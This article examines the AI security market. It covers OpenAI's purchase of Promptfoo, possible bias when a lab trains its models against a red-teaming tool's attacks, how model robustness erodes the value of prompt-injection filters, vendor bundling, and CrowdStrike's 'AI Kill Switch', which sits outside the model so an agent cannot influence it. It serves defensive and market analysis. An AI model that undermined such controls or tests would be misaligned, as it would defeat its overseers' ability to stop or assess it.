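Promptfoo makes tools that developers use to attack language models and agents and compare how well they resist. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy the company. Kovacs reports in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and was worth an estimated $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Promptfoo said that a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tools.

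OpenAI plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents. This could improve security, because developers who might never find, buy and install a separate testing tool will probably look at a failed test if it appears on the same screen as the agent.

But OpenAI will also own a tool that its customers can use to decide whether to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could favour its own models through the choice of attacks, the default settings or the judge. There is no evidence that it has done so. It has promised to keep developing the free open-source version, which anyone can inspect and run with a different judge, so crude favouritism would be risky.

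A comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models using Promptfoo could become unfair without anyone intending it. If OpenAI trains its models to resist Promptfoo's attacks before release, they will do well on the tool, just as a filter does well on prompts it was trained on. Anthropic's models would have had less training against those attacks. The results would accurately measure resistance to Promptfoo's attacks but overstate how well OpenAI's models resist others.

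A buyer who distrusts Promptfoo for this reason will find few widely used alternatives without the same problem. The other three tools on Dreadnode's list of the most widely adopted belong to Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta, which also train models. Promptfoo was the only tool on the list not owned by a company that trains models until OpenAI bought it. A sensible precaution is to compare models using at least two tools from different owners, and to add some attacks written for the buyer's own system.

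### How AI labs compete with vendors

Labs compete most directly with filter vendors, because a more resistant model leaves fewer successful attacks for a filter to prevent. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7.14% against Opus 4.8 to 0.54% against Opus 5. If a company's agent faced 1,000 such attacks a year at those rates, each success cost $10,000, and a filter stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the filter would prevent $357,000 in annual losses with Opus 4.8 and $27,000 with Opus 5.

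| Model | Successful attacks without a filter | Attacks the filter stops | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 71 | 36 | About $360,000 |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 3 | About $27,000 |

The filter performs equally well in both rows, but its value to the customer drops by more than 90%. The customer gets the improved model from the lab without paying separately for its resistance. In practice the filter might do even worse with the newer model, because an attack subtle enough to mislead Opus 5 may also get past the filter.

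Two things help the vendors. A lab's progress against one attacker may not last, as happened when the stronger version of Shade was used in coding tests against Opus 5. Companies also give better models more access, so each successful attack costs them more. If that cost rose from $10,000 to $130,000, the filter would be worth about as much as before.

Labs also add their own filters. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, says in Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that standalone products for detecting prompt injection are "on borrowed time", and he expects model providers and the gateways that connect companies to models to absorb them. He also expects AI inventories and model file scanners to become features of larger products.

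Care thinks the products that last will be those that decide, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. Labs are at a disadvantage here. For example, the lab that supplied the hospital's model doesn't control the booking system and may not know which patient sent an email. A company that uses models from three labs will also want one set of rules for all of them, and none of those labs has much reason to provide it.

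Labs are also important customers for some of the security companies they compete with. HiddenLayer says it helps a leading model provider protect more than 700 million weekly users, and Alice and Gray Swan test models for labs. Labs' efforts to make their models more secure can therefore bring business to red teams, but they also reduce demand for filters.

The labs' purchases go beyond tools for attacking models. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology uses the computer's hardware to isolate sensitive data while an AI system works on it. This can stop someone with access to the computer from reading the data, but it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing that data to a stranger.

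### How a bundle beats a better product

An incumbent can win a sale without having the best filter. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* argues that "procurement bundling" threatens independent companies, because a new supplier has to get through legal review, security checks and budget approval. Cisco and SentinelOne can sell red teaming and filters to customers who have already approved them as suppliers.

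Suppose a startup's filter saves a bank $100,000 a year and costs $60,000, and approving the startup takes another $25,000 of staff time. The bank comes out $15,000 ahead. Its existing firewall vendor offers a worse filter that saves only $50,000 but costs $20,000 and needs no new approval. With that filter, the bank comes out $30,000 ahead. The bank should choose the worse filter, even if it knows exactly how well each one works.

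If the firewall vendor includes its filter free, the bank already has $50,000 of protection, so the startup's better filter adds at most another $50,000. After the $25,000 approval cost, the startup could charge no more than $25,000. A startup that needs $60,000 per customer to stay in business would have to find customers without such a bundle or sell itself to a company that offers one.

A survey by BCG (2025) found that, for most kinds of security product, far more security chiefs expected to reduce their number of vendors than to increase it. PitchBook (2025) found that security companies that sell only one or two types of product struggle to grow large or gain pricing power.

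Developer platforms can bundle AI security too. Anaconda, which supplies tools for data science and AI development, bought the startup Enkrypt AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). A developer who gets tests and filters from Anaconda or OpenAI's Frontier may never ask the security department for a separate product.

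Bundling may give a company an AI filter it would otherwise never have bought, and it leaves the company with fewer contracts to manage. But a product can get a new owner before the customer's contract expires. Zscaler bought the startup SPLX in late 2025, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler a year later for $43.9 billion. Once the deal closes, CrowdStrike will own SPLX, Pangea, Fiddler and Dreadnode, and it will have little reason to maintain four overlapping products. Forrester advises customers to ask which features are available now and whether the vendor will sell them separately.

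### Two readings of the acquisitions

Forrester gives evidence for both explanations of why incumbents bought startups. It says conventional tools "don't understand prompt injection" and that incumbents wanted products and "PhD-level experts" they didn't have. It also says they wanted above all to avoid being the only large vendor "without an AI security story". An incumbent with that motive might buy a startup whether or not its product worked, particularly if customers couldn't tell. An acquisition alone is therefore weak evidence for the vendors' claim, but the two explanations imply different outcomes afterwards.

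| | If AI security is a distinct skill | If it is becoming a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Incumbents keep paying highly for expert teams, and customers pay extra for good products | Acquisition prices fall as the skill spreads, and customers pay little or nothing extra |
| Independent companies | Several grow large because they outperform bundled products | Most sell early or close, and a few survive as testers |
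| Product design | AI security stays separate, with its own tests and specialists | It becomes a set of options in firewalls, identity systems and cloud security |

Acquisition prices fit the first reading better. They haven't fallen, and the Zenity deal is the largest in the table. F5 and CrowdStrike also made more acquisitions after buying AI security companies in 2025, which suggests that one purchase hadn't given them all the skills they needed. But the price depends on the kind of skill. Writing attacks on models is perhaps the most distinctive skill in the field, yet Dreadnode sold for $95 million, and Promptfoo's last known valuation was $86 million. The highest price in 2026 was for a company that tracks agents and enforces rules about what they may do, which is closer to conventional security.

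Independent companies have a mixed record. The market is only a few years old, and more than one in ten of the catalogue's products already belong to companies that have been bought. But HiddenLayer and Straiker still raised large sums in 2026. Their investors may believe they will outperform the incumbents, or may expect an incumbent to buy them. Better evidence that a startup can stay independent would be continued growth after its customers' existing suppliers began including a rival product for free.

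Product design favours the second reading. CrowdStrike is making Fiddler part of its Falcon platform and adding Dreadnode's tests to another part. Palo Alto Networks is making the startup Portkey the gateway for Prisma AIRS. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, describes CrowdStrike's new "AI Kill Switch", which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. Security teams have long done the same to infected computers. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, promotes the switch by saying that it "lives outside the model", where an agent can't influence it.

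In *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, industry analyst Zeus Kerravala (2026) calls it "the biggest mistake" to see agents as just another kind of application, because their behaviour can change whenever someone updates the model, adds a tool or gives them a new data source. Kerravala recommends testing an agent again after every such change. That is good advice, but the article is about Fortinet, a maker of network firewalls, buying a startup so that it can sell such tests alongside its other products.

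The two readings are compatible if they apply to different stages of the work. Finding out how a model can be misled takes specialists, and incumbents had too few of them, but most customers want the results in a product they already use. Privette sees the same kind of absorption that took place in cloud security, where the skill still had value. Google paid $32 billion for the cloud security company Wiz, about 45 times what F5 is paying for Zenity. The risk in AI security is that an incumbent buys a research team for its reputation, adds the team's filter to a bundle, and then lets the research lapse. Customers would see no change in the product, while attackers would keep finding new ways past the filter.
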